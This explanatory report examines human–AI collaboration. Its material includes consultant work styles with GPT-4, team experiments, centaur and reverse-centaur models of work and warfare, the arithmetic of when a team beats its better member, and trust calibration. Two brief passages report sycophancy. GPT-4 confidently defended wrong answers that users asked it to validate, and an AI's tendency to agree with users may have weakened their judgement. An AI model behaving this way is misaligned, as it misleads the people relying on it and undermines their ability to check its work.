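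Centaurs, 14 per cent of the consultants, kept control of both. They asked GPT-4 for background on an industry, a method, or help polishing text they had written. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a consultant who asked how to calculate a market's growth rate from 2013 to 2017, then did the calculation in Excel.

Cyborgs made up 60 per cent. They chose what to work on but let GPT-4 shape much of how they did it. They broke the problem into pieces, gave the model a role, challenged its answers and asked it to check them. The remaining 27 per cent (the figures are rounded) were self-automators, who typically pasted all the data into one prompt. Of these, 44 per cent left the output unchanged and the rest made only superficial edits.

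Centaurs recommended the right course most often, and both centaurs and cyborgs wrote more persuasive memos than self-automators. When cyborgs asked GPT-4 to validate a wrong answer, it sometimes produced a confident defence of that answer, which some of them believed. Asking the same model again is a weak check because whatever caused the first error may cause it again.

The ranking deserves some caution because consultants picked their own styles. Centaurs may have been more accurate because they were already better at the problem, and there were only about 34 of them. The task may also have favored them. The later study may have used the harder problem from the original experiment, since the task descriptions match and 244 consultants had GPT-4 in each. If so, the researchers had selected the problem because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, which would give an advantage to people who relied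 on it less. On a task that GPT-4 handled well, self-automators might have lost little accuracy and saved a lot of time.

Candelon and colleagues also conclude that centaurs deepened their knowledge of the business, cyborgs learned to work with AI and self-automators did neither. But consultants with GPT-4 spent only about half an hour on the harder problem, which is very little time to gain or lose expertise, though the conclusion seems plausible over a career.

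Their warning about measurement is more convincing. A self-automator who accepts the first draft and a cyborg who argues with the AI through ten versions before accepting the last may both submit text written almost entirely by the AI, so a firm that counts edits or acceptances could not tell them apart.

### AI alongside one person or two

The BCG consultants worked alone, but many companies give such problems to teams. At the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, early product ideas usually come from small groups of research and commercial staff. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI joins such a pair or replaces one of its members.

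In a 2024 experiment, 791 employees each spent a day on a real problem from their own business unit. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in a pair, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side, who worked together over video. Experts scored each solution from 1 to 10 without knowing which group it came from.

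| | Number | Average quality compared with working alone without AI | Solutions in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 154 people | – | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 pairs | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 people | +0.37 standard deviations | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 pairs | +0.39 standard deviations | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. AI raised the scores of people working alone by 0.37 standard deviations, or about 9.6 per cent. Pairs with AI scored only about 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Comparing the two gains, Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that roughly 60 per cent of the benefit to people working alone came from AI doing what a colleague would otherwise have done. They call the estimate indicative because pairs and individuals used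 the tool differently.

A colleague may still matter for the best ideas. Pairs with AI produced ideas in the top tenth about two and a half times as often as people working alone without AI. But their lead over pairs without AI was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that adding AI to a pair produces more of these ideas.

AI also had some of the same effect as bringing two departments together. R&D staff working alone without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff marketing ones, but when they used AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. AI also helped employees who seldom worked on new products. Working alone with it, they did about as well as pairs that included someone with regular experience of the job.

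In the experiment, people using AI were worse than pairs without it at choosing their best idea. Everyone had to produce five ideas and choose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time and people with AI about 37 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. AI improved all five ideas enough to outweigh the poorer choices, but a firm could presumably do better still by having people judge the ideas more independently of the tool. The researchers suggest that the AI's tendency to agree with users may have weakened their judgement, or that people knew the ideas less well because they had not developed them unaided. The experiment did not test either explanation.

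Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final text, while some kept none and used the tool only to help them think. Solutions written with AI were more than twice as long as those of people working alone without it. Two findings count against the possibility that the extra length impressed the evaluators. Longer solutions did not score higher among participants without AI, and the AI groups' ideas were already better before anyone wrote them up.

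People with AI reported more enthusiasm and less anxiety after the task, but they were less likely to expect their solution to rank in the top 10%. They had received an hour's training in using the tool, so the experiment measured the combined effect of AI and training. As in the mammography trial, there was no AI-only group.

### Centaur warfighting

Military planners borrowed the idea of the centaur from chess. In November 2015, Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, told a conference in California about the amateurs who had won the 2005 freestyle tournament. Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* (2015) reports that he wanted machines to help people "make better decisions faster". This goal was part of his "third offset strategy", a plan to counter rivals' military strength with AI and autonomous systems.

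The defence analyst Paul Scharre named the idea "centaur warfighting". In *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, Scharre (2015) argued that teams of humans and machines were the best at chess and would be the best in combat too. Even if he was right about chess then, the inference was weak, because a chess player's opponent has to wait for a reply, whereas a missile keeps approaching while the team decides what to do.

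Work used the idea for two different things. According to DSIAC's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), he distinguished "collaboration", in which a computer helps a human decide, from "combat teaming", in which crewed and uncrewed vehicles operate together. His best example of collaboration was the F-35 fighter, whose computers combine data from many sensors and display the result in the pilot's helmet. The pilot then decides, much as the loan officer does. For combat teaming, he described a pilot with four uncrewed aircraft and six settings to choose from. One setting would make an aircraft scan an area and fire at anything that did not return a friendly identification signal.

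With that setting, the pilot chooses a rule and the aircraft applies it to each target. A friendly plane with a broken transponder would satisfy the rule, and the pilot might not learn of the mistake until after the launch. This is hard to reconcile with Work's statement in Brussels in 2016 that humans would always make the decisions on lethal force, "period". In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, he went on to describe an attack by 60 missiles, too many for anyone to sort through. He said the human would still make the decision in that case, but the machine would do what it was programmed to do. "The human decides" can therefore mean that a person approves every shot or that a person switches on a system that then chooses its own shots.

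Military writers say that a person is "in the loop" if the system cannot act without them, and "on the loop" if it acts unless they intervene. Scharre's model of a centaur was a US gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. It can fire on its own, but military doctrine requires an operator to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. He accepted that faster combat may move more operators from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where the system's errors take effect if the operator reacts too late.

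Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, doubt that humans will lead these teams. They argue that AI was improving faster than robotics, so machines would be able to pick targets and plan routes long before they could clear a building or load weapons on a ship. It would then make sense for AI to give the orders and people to carry them out. They call such a team a minotaur, after the monster with a bull's head on a human body.

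Scharre's main objection to handing command to AI is that it copes badly with unexpected situations and moral dilemmas. Sparrow and Henschke reply that the setting often makes the judgement easier, for instance where every enemy submarine in an area is a legitimate target. They add that quicker command by machines could prevent friendly fire and save soldiers' lives, which would give armies a moral reason to adopt it. Their reply is much more convincing at sea and in the air than in a city, where it is hard to tell who is a legitimate target.

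### The reverse centaur

Sparrow and Henschke say that minotaurs already exist in civilian work. In Amazon's warehouses, algorithms send instructions to workers' handheld devices on what to collect and where to find it. The software also determines where each product is stored, and it spreads goods around to save time, so workers could not find them without it. Even a worker who was sure an instruction was wrong would have little information to act on. Software assigns many long-distance truck drivers their loads and routes, monitors their speed and sometimes penalises them automatically.

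In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, the writer Cory Doctorow contrasts the centaur with the "reverse centaur", a person whom a machine uses as its assistant. He uses the distinction to explain why some people find working with AI a delight and others an ordeal. His 2026 book on the subject gives three examples, which Progressive Geographies lists in *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI* (2026): a driver who must deliver all day without stopping, a warehouse worker without toilet or meal breaks, and a programmer who has to review impossible amounts of AI-written code.

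The warehouse comes close to a combination that the BCG researchers looked for but did not find, in which AI selects the task and a human carries it out. Consultants could decide for themselves how much work to hand over, but as Doctorow points out, employers make that choice for warehouse workers. The military ethicists Sparrow and Henschke describe much the same reversal as Doctorow, but they think machine command may sometimes protect the people under it, while Doctorow asks whom the technology serves and whom it is used against.

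Doctorow's programmer is the most useful case for anyone designing a workflow, because the job looks like ordinary review, in which the AI drafts and a human approves, but the programmer doesn't control the pace. Suppose the programmer can carefully check 300 lines of code an hour and the AI produces 6,000 lines a day. Checking them all that carefully would take 20 hours, so in an eight-hour day at least 60 per cent of the code gets a hurried look or none. The programmer still approves all of it. *Doctorow's reverse centaur belongs inside AI safety*, a critical review of the book, mentions a related job, that of a junior employee whom a firm hires mainly to take the blame when the AI fails.

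## When a human–AI team is more accurate than its better member

In the loan example, the officer had to overrule more bad recommendations than good ones to do better than the software. Algebra shows how demanding that is. Suppose her final answer is always either her own first answer or the software's. The applications fall into the same four groups as before, and each letter below stands for one group's share of all applications.

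| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right at first | b | h |
| Officer wrong at first | a | n |

On her own, the officer would be right in b + h of the cases, and the software would be right in b + a. How well they do together depends on the cases where they disagree. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates to describe what people do in those cases:

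- Relative AI reliance (f): of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (k): of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

If the officer always keeps an answer that the software agrees with, the team's accuracy is:

b + a·f + h·k

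The software alone scores b + a, so the team beats it only if:

h·k > a·(1 − f)

The left side is the share of cases in which she rightly overrules the software, and the right side is the share in which she wrongly does so. The team must also beat the officer alone, which requires a·f > h·(1 − k). This condition is usually easy to meet when the software is much more accurate than she is. In the earlier example of 100 applications, f was 11 out of 16 and k was 2 out of 6, so the team did not beat the software.

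### Why a better AI is harder to improve on

Suppose the officer is right on 70 per cent of applications and the software on 90 per cent, and that their errors are independent, so she is just as likely to be right on an application that the software gets wrong as on any other. Then a = 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and h = 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. If k is 0.6, she corrects the software on 0.07 × 0.6 = 0.042 of the total, or 4.2 applications in every 100. For the team to be more accurate than the software, she must reject its recommendation on fewer than 4.2 of the 27 applications where it is right and she is wrong, which means that f must be above about 84 per cent.

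If the bank buys better software that is right 98 per cent of the time, a rises to 0.294 and h falls to 0.014. With the same k, she rescues fewer than one application in 100, and f must exceed about 97 per cent. Her judgement is as good as before, but she has fewer errors to catch and slightly more chances to introduce new ones. The same arithmetic may help explain why human partners lost most of their advantage in chess as engines improved.

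Another way to write the condition is k / (1 − f) > a / h. When the officer and the software disagree, k is how often she keeps a right answer, and 1 − f is how often she keeps a wrong one. She has to be nearly four times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one with the 90 per cent software, and 21 times as likely with the 98 per cent software. If she keeps both equally often, the team's accuracy lies between hers and the software's, so it cannot beat the better of the two.

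People in an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues came close to that last case. About 200 online participants each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their answers. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. When the AI disagreed, participants who saw only its verdict kept 71.9 per cent of their right answers, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise bad advice. But these participants also kept 70.4 per cent of their wrong answers, so they seem mostly to have stuck with their first answers. Their accuracy was 55.5 per cent before the advice and 53.9 per cent after it. The formula gives 54.3 per cent if their errors are assumed to be independent of the AI's.

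A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI. Its relative AI reliance was 38.9 per cent, compared with 29.6 per cent in the first group, and its relative self-reliance was only slightly lower. But the second group's final answers were not significantly better than its initial answers.

Other kinds of explanation have raised one rate and lowered the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance but lower relative self-reliance than explanations that only highlighted features. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports the opposite from an image-classification experiment with 126 people, in which explanations shown with confidence scores raised self-reliance and lowered AI reliance. Under the formula, whether such a change improves accuracy depends on a and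 h as well as the size of each shift. When a is 0.27 and h is 0.07, a one-point rise in f adds as much accuracy as a rise of nearly four points in k.

### When both make the same mistakes

It is generous to assume that the officer and the software make errors independently. A forged payslip may fool both, and that shared mistake moves the case from h to n, where both answers are wrong. The table keeps the officer's accuracy at 70 per cent and k at 0.6.

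| Software's accuracy | Errors | Only software right (a) | Only officer right (h) | Neither right (n) | f must exceed | Highest possible team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Independent | 27% | 7% | 3% | 84% | 97% |
| 90% | Mostly shared | 23% | 3% | 7% | 92% | 93% |
| 98% | Independent | 29.4% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 97% | 99.4% |

In the second row, the officer is right on only three of the ten applications that the software gets wrong. Neither has become less accurate, but the team has much less to gain. If h fell to zero, even perfect judgement about when to trust the software could not make the team more accurate than the software alone.

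The most accurate AI is therefore not always the best partner. Suppose a different program is right on 88 per cent of applications, but the officer is right on every one that it gets wrong. If f is 0.85 and k is 0.6, she and this program together reach 90.7 per cent, compared with 88.4 per cent when she works with the 90 per cent program in the second row.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only a choice between two finished answers, the person's and the AI's, so it leaves out cases where both start out wrong and they find the right answer together. Schemmer and colleagues exclude those cases because they regard them as collaboration rather than reliance.

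Such cases may matter a good deal with chatbots. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The participants worked alone and then with one of two language models from 2024, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. They did better with AI than alone even on questions the AI could not solve by itself.

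Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice and explanations but could not reply. People with AI did worse than people without it on every question the AI got wrong. The contrast suggests that conversation produced the extra gains, although the two experiments also used different tasks.

Like the records of centaur chess players, their results also suggest that working well with AI is partly a separate skill from working well alone. At least 38 per cent of the variation in people's ability to work with the AI was unrelated to how well they did alone. People whose prompts showed more awareness of what the AI knew or needed to know tended to do better with it, but no better alone.

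The formula also leaves out any effect the AI has on the officer's first judgement. She may read the file less carefully once she expects help. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The formula also does not distinguish between kinds of error. A bank may lose far more by approving a bad loan than by refusing a good one, so a team that makes more mistakes could still cost it less.

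### Pooled evidence up to mid-2023

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to find out how often teams beat their better member. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A positive figure in the table means the team did better than the comparison in that row.

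| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

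AI usually helped people, but on average the team did worse than its better member alone. Teams did better on creation tasks, which asked for open-ended work such as text or images, than on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. That difference was statistically significant, but the teams' gain over their better member on creation tasks was not, and it came from only 34 results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can do well. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of a task in advance.

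Two tasks from one study illustrate the last two rows of the table. The study used the same design for both.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this for these two tasks. If human and AI errors were independent, exactly one of the pair would have been right on about 48 of every 100 reviews. The teams would then have got about 60 per cent of those reviews right, fewer than the 69 per cent they would have got right by always following the AI. On the same assumption, the teams got about 86 per cent of such cases right on the bird images, more than the 61 per cent they would have got right by always keeping the human's answer.

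The general pattern could also have a simpler cause. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision, and a person who ignores the AI performs exactly as well as a human alone. If humans are the better member, that person only needs to follow a little well-chosen advice to beat the standard. If the AI is better, someone who mostly ignores it stays well below the standard. For example, f = 0.4 and k = 0.9 would give about 84 per cent on the birds, which is better than either member, and 67 per cent on the reviews, which is worse than the AI.

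Results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. The experiments end in June 2023, only months after chatbots came into wide use, and about 85 per cent of the results came from decision tasks.

### Newer evidence with language models

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents find and read the studies, extract the figures, and update the results as new papers appear. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.52.

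The estimate of the shortfall is based on only 171 results, because 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced the shortfall to 0.20. Automated extraction could also have introduced errors, although an auditing agent from a different model family rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found none wrong. Nearly all of these studies are newer than those in the 2024 analysis, so the similar result is good evidence that the earlier finding did not depend on old technology.

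Teams that divided the work between the person and the AI did better, relative to their better member, than teams that didn't. This fits the argument about creation tasks, but Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory because studies that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

Evidence from medicine is much thinner. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies that compared clinicians with and without a language model, and only two of them contributed to the pooled estimate of accuracy. Clinicians with AI were an estimated 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval, from 0.08 to 32.74, is so wide that the estimate is almost uninformative. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always do better than the AI. *Large Language Models in Clinical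 Trial Recruitment* reports that a broader review by Liu and colleagues, covering 52 studies of human–AI teams in healthcare, also found that teams beat both members less often than expected.

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of expert players and AI agents did better at question answering than either the humans or the AI alone. The study involved 23 experts and 16 agents over 24 matches, and the experts worked as centaurs who could choose when and how to use the agents. They missed only 3.7 per cent of their opportunities to adopt a correct suggestion, and the AI misled them in 1.5 per cent of cases. But when an AI agreed with their own wrong first answer, they failed to adopt a correct suggestion 60.7 per cent of the time.

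### Can people learn when to trust an AI?

The expert players were used to finding out whether an answer was right, but most participants in the older experiments never did. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found only ten in which participants received the correct answer after each case. In a typical study, people did about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice or feedback. Berger and colleagues argue that such experiments underestimate what teams can achieve, because people have no chance to learn where the AI is reliable.

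The analysis compared the studies by whether people received feedback and whether the AI explained its answers. The figures again compare the team with its better member.

| Studies | Results | Hedges' g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
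| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback made the largest difference when the AI also gave explanations, and no clear difference when it didn't, perhaps because people need feedback to learn which explanations indicate a good answer. A loan officer who never hears how her loans turn out may find every fluent explanation equally convincing.

The reanalysis offers a plausible explanation for much of the missing synergy but does not establish it. The most encouraging estimate comes from 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment, so the studies that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways. The pattern held when the researchers accounted for the other study characteristics in the original analysis one at a time.

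Learning also does not automatically make a team more accurate than its better member. In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, people learned to follow a more accurate AI when they had useful information about it. That would bring a team closer to the AI's accuracy, but to exceed it, people would have to learn which of the AI's answers to reject.

Many jobs don't provide the feedback this requires. A bank may wait years to see whether a borrower repays, and it seldom finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The idw press release *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) notes that chatbots might make personal feedback easier to provide, but it is not yet known whether the findings apply to language models.

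### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a loan officer who knows how accurate the software is can misuse its advice if she doesn't realise that it repeats what she already knows. Suppose she gives positive points to evidence for approving a loan and negative points to evidence against it. The applicant's payslips are worth +2, but a worrying interview is worth −3, so the total is −1 and she should refuse. The software uses only the payslips and recommends approval with a score of +2. If she adds that to her own total, she gets +1 and approves the loan because she has counted the payslips twice.

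Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Researchers at MIT and Northwestern University modeled it mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) and then in a paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The first paper splits the effect of assistance into the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge and the loss from using it badly. Assistance makes a real person do worse whenever the loss is larger than the value, although a perfectly rational person could never do worse by seeing more evidence.

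The later paper calculates when that happens. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and β is the weight the person gives the AI's evidence, where 1 means full weight. For someone who ignores overlap completely, an AI can do harm only if λ > 1 − β/2. At full weight, harm becomes possible once the person already has more than half of the AI's evidence. At half weight, the overlap has to exceed three-quarters, so a little distrust protects people from double counting. In the loan example, an officer who gave the software a weight of 0.4 would add only 0.8 points, reach −0.2 and still refuse.

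The AI's accuracy also affects whether a high overlap does harm. The paper's formulas give these results for a person who is right 70 per cent of the time when working alone, gives the AI full weight and ignores the overlap.

| Overlap | Person does best alone | Team does best | AI does best alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Never | AI accuracy below about 75% | Above about 75% |
| 90% | AI accuracy below about 68% | About 68% to 71% | Above about 71% |

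At 90 per cent overlap, the team is more accurate than its better member only within a very narrow range. Under the paper's formulas, a team that ignores overlap completely can be less accurate than its better member, but never less accurate than both. The formulas therefore don't support the university's press release, carried in WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, which describes a team with 90 per cent overlap as doing worse than either member would alone.

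Kong and colleagues tested their model on the questions and answers that Riedl and Weidmann used. They found little double counting, mainly because there was little overlap, which they estimated at about 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. They could also rule out complete correlation neglect. The larger problem was that people gave the AI only about 29 per cent of the weight they should have. At that weight, the overlap would have to exceed 86 per cent before the AI could do harm.

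GPT-4o alone was right 88.4 per cent of the time, and people working with it were right 85.1 per cent of the time. When they disagreed with it, they followed its answer about 70 per cent of the time. A simulated decision rule that followed it in 92 per cent of disagreements would have raised the team's accuracy to 87.7 per cent, still below the AI alone. With Llama, a similar rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the real participants, probably because the participants could read the model's reasoning and reject answers that made no sense.

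Riedl and Weidmann reach the opposite conclusion about GPT-4o from the same data. They estimate that it was 71 per cent accurate on its own and find that people working with it did better. Kong and colleagues kept only cases in which the AI committed to one of the lettered answers, which probably removed many of its failures. To judge whether a team beats the AI, researchers have to decide how the AI would work without the person, including what happens when it gives no usable answer.

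Better evidence of correlation neglect among professionals comes from a 2023 working paper on radiologists (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023). It found that they gave the AI's predictions too little weight and also failed to allow for the overlap between those predictions and what they already knew. Alex Moehring, who co-wrote the paper, told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that developers might train AI to focus on information that people are not already using. Kong and colleagues recommend the same. In the loan example, software that examined bank transactions the officer never reads could help her more than a slightly more accurate program that examined the payslips she already reads.

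The radiology researchers also concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these errors, hospitals should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, and seldom to both. Dividing cases this way can make the team more accurate than either member, without anyone having to judge advice. Suppose the software that is 90 per cent accurate reports high confidence on 80 of 100 applications and gets 79 of them right, but gets only 11 of the other 20 right. If the officer decides those 20 instead and gets 14 right, the team gets 93 right in total. Agarwal and colleagues found that dividing cases this way captured nearly all of the available benefit, and that also showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing.

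Whether a human–AI team is more accurate than its better member depends on whether the AI is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, when the agents and the experts disagreed, the agents' stated confidence predicted who was right little better than chance.

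## How people decide whether to follow an AI, and how well their trust matches its accuracy

When an AI sounds as sure of its wrong answers as of its right ones, people need another way to decide which to follow. A loan officer, for example, may form her own view of an application before she reads the AI's recommendation. After reading it, she judges whether she or the software is more likely to be right and decides whether checking is worth her time. Then she makes a decision or passes the file to someone else. Different things can mislead her at each step.

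### From the first look to the final answer

An officer who has not formed her own view cannot notice that she disagrees with the software's recommendation. The recommendation may also become an anchor, a starting point that pulls later estimates towards it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the prices swayed them as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted the influence, while most of the agents denied it and said they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

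The wording of an AI's answer can mislead people, because a language model writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), users easily catch obvious errors but miss false but plausible citations and mistakes in mostly correct summaries. A chatbot also gives a single answer, where a web search might turn up conflicting sources. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, argue that seeing only one answer removes a reason to pause.

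In principle, the officer should then follow whichever answer is more likely to be right on this application. She seldom knows how likely each is to be right, and people follow AI both too often and too rarely. In the 1990s, researchers who studied pilots and other operators described automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated aid's output instead of looking for information oneself. This can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the aid raised no alarm.

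In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even one who did worse. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person, which they called algorithm appreciation. Both findings can be true because the experiments differed in what people had seen the algorithm do and in what they could choose instead.

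The same person may trust an AI too little in one situation and too much in another. *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, an article from the French business school IÉSEG, describes three experiments in which people tended to dismiss an AI's contrary suggestion as a malfunction when events matched their expectations. When something unexpected happened, they stopped working on the problem and tried to make sense of the suggestion. If they couldn't, they tended to assume that the AI was right and that they had failed to understand it. They relied on it even more when its suggestion was plainly absurd.

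Whether to check is partly a question of cost. Let p be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss from a wrong decision and c the cost of checking. Checking pays on average if:

p · d · L > c

Suppose a wrong decision costs the bank £1,000, a check takes £20 of the officer's time, and her checks catch half of the errors. If the software is wrong on 10 per cent of applications, each check saves £50 on average and is worth making. If it is wrong on only 2 per cent, a check saves £10 on average, so she should skip it. Every error the better software makes will then get through, but that is only two in every 100 applications, compared with the five she would have missed before. The bank still gains unless those rare errors are unusually expensive.

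Expertise affects the decision to check an AI's work, because an expert is more likely to find an error. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less. The sample is small, and participants had to think aloud, which may have made them more careful than usual.

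However, skill does not always protect people from bad advice. The Transmitter also describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Bad advice can harm the performance of highly skilled readers the most, because their initial judgments are more often right.

### How researchers measure calibration

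Researchers can measure calibration overall or case by case. To measure it overall, they ask a user to estimate how many of, say, 100 recommendations are right and compare the estimate with the true number. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which compares a university's chatbot with ChatGPT, proposes extending this approach to other beliefs, such as beliefs about how often a chatbot makes things up or how private it is.

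An officer's trust in the software can match its overall accuracy perfectly, and she can still follow it on the wrong cases. Suppose she knows the software is right on 90 of 100 applications, and concludes that she should overrule it ten times. Each application is either approved or refused, so overruling an error always corrects it.

| Recommendations she overrules | Errors corrected | Good recommendations rejected | Correct decisions |
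|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Ten good ones | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Ten at random (average result) | 1 | 9 | 82 |
| Ten, of which half are errors | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| All ten errors | 10 | 0 | 100 |

Her estimate of the software's accuracy is exactly right in every row. But in the second row, she follows the software on all ten applications where it is wrong, and she would have done better to follow it on every application.

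To measure calibration case by case, researchers ask people how likely each recommendation is to be right. They then group the answers by confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share of its recommendations that were right. They can also calculate a Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right recommendation and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The three officers below are all 90 per cent confident on average.

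| Officer | Stated confidence | Recommendations | Of these, right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100 | 90 | 0.090 |
| B | 95% | 50 | 45 | 0.093 |
| | 85% | 50 | 45 | |
| C | 95% | 80 | 76 | 0.080 |
| | 70% | 20 | 14 | |

Officer A's confidence matches the software's accuracy exactly but doesn't help her find its errors. Officer B is more confident in some recommendations than others, but for no good reason. Only officer C can use her confidence to choose which files to check. The software is still right about 14 of the 20 files she doubts, so she needs further evidence from each one before overruling it.

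### Calibration with language models

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports how 192 people said they dealt with false but plausible answers from language models. After finding such errors, people adjusted their trust to the context rather than distrusting the models across the board. Their trust depended on factors including how risky the task seemed, how much was at stake and how much they knew about the subject. Some also relied on intuition to spot errors.

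Well-calibrated users would behave this way. But because the study was qualitative, it shows only that people adjust their trust, not whether they adjust it by the right amount.

In experiments, Shaw and Nave at the Wharton School gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and secretly varied whether the AI's answers were right. According to ProPakistani's *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident*, people accepted the AI's answers 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell good answers from bad to some extent. Marcoccia and colleagues report that people who consulted an erring AI in those experiments became less accurate and more confident, and that neither payment for accuracy nor time pressure removed the effect.

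### Why a trust questionnaire does not measure reliance

Questionnaires usually measure trust in the system as a whole, often after the work is over, whereas reliance is what a person did on each case. Questionnaire scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the system's accuracy.

In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) studied 66 people solving sliding-block puzzles. Participants either pressed a button to get help or set a timer that brought help after a period of inactivity. The same algorithm supplied the shortest possible solution in both versions, and participants performed about equally well. Those who used the timer thought more highly of the AI, a difference that the quality of its advice cannot explain.

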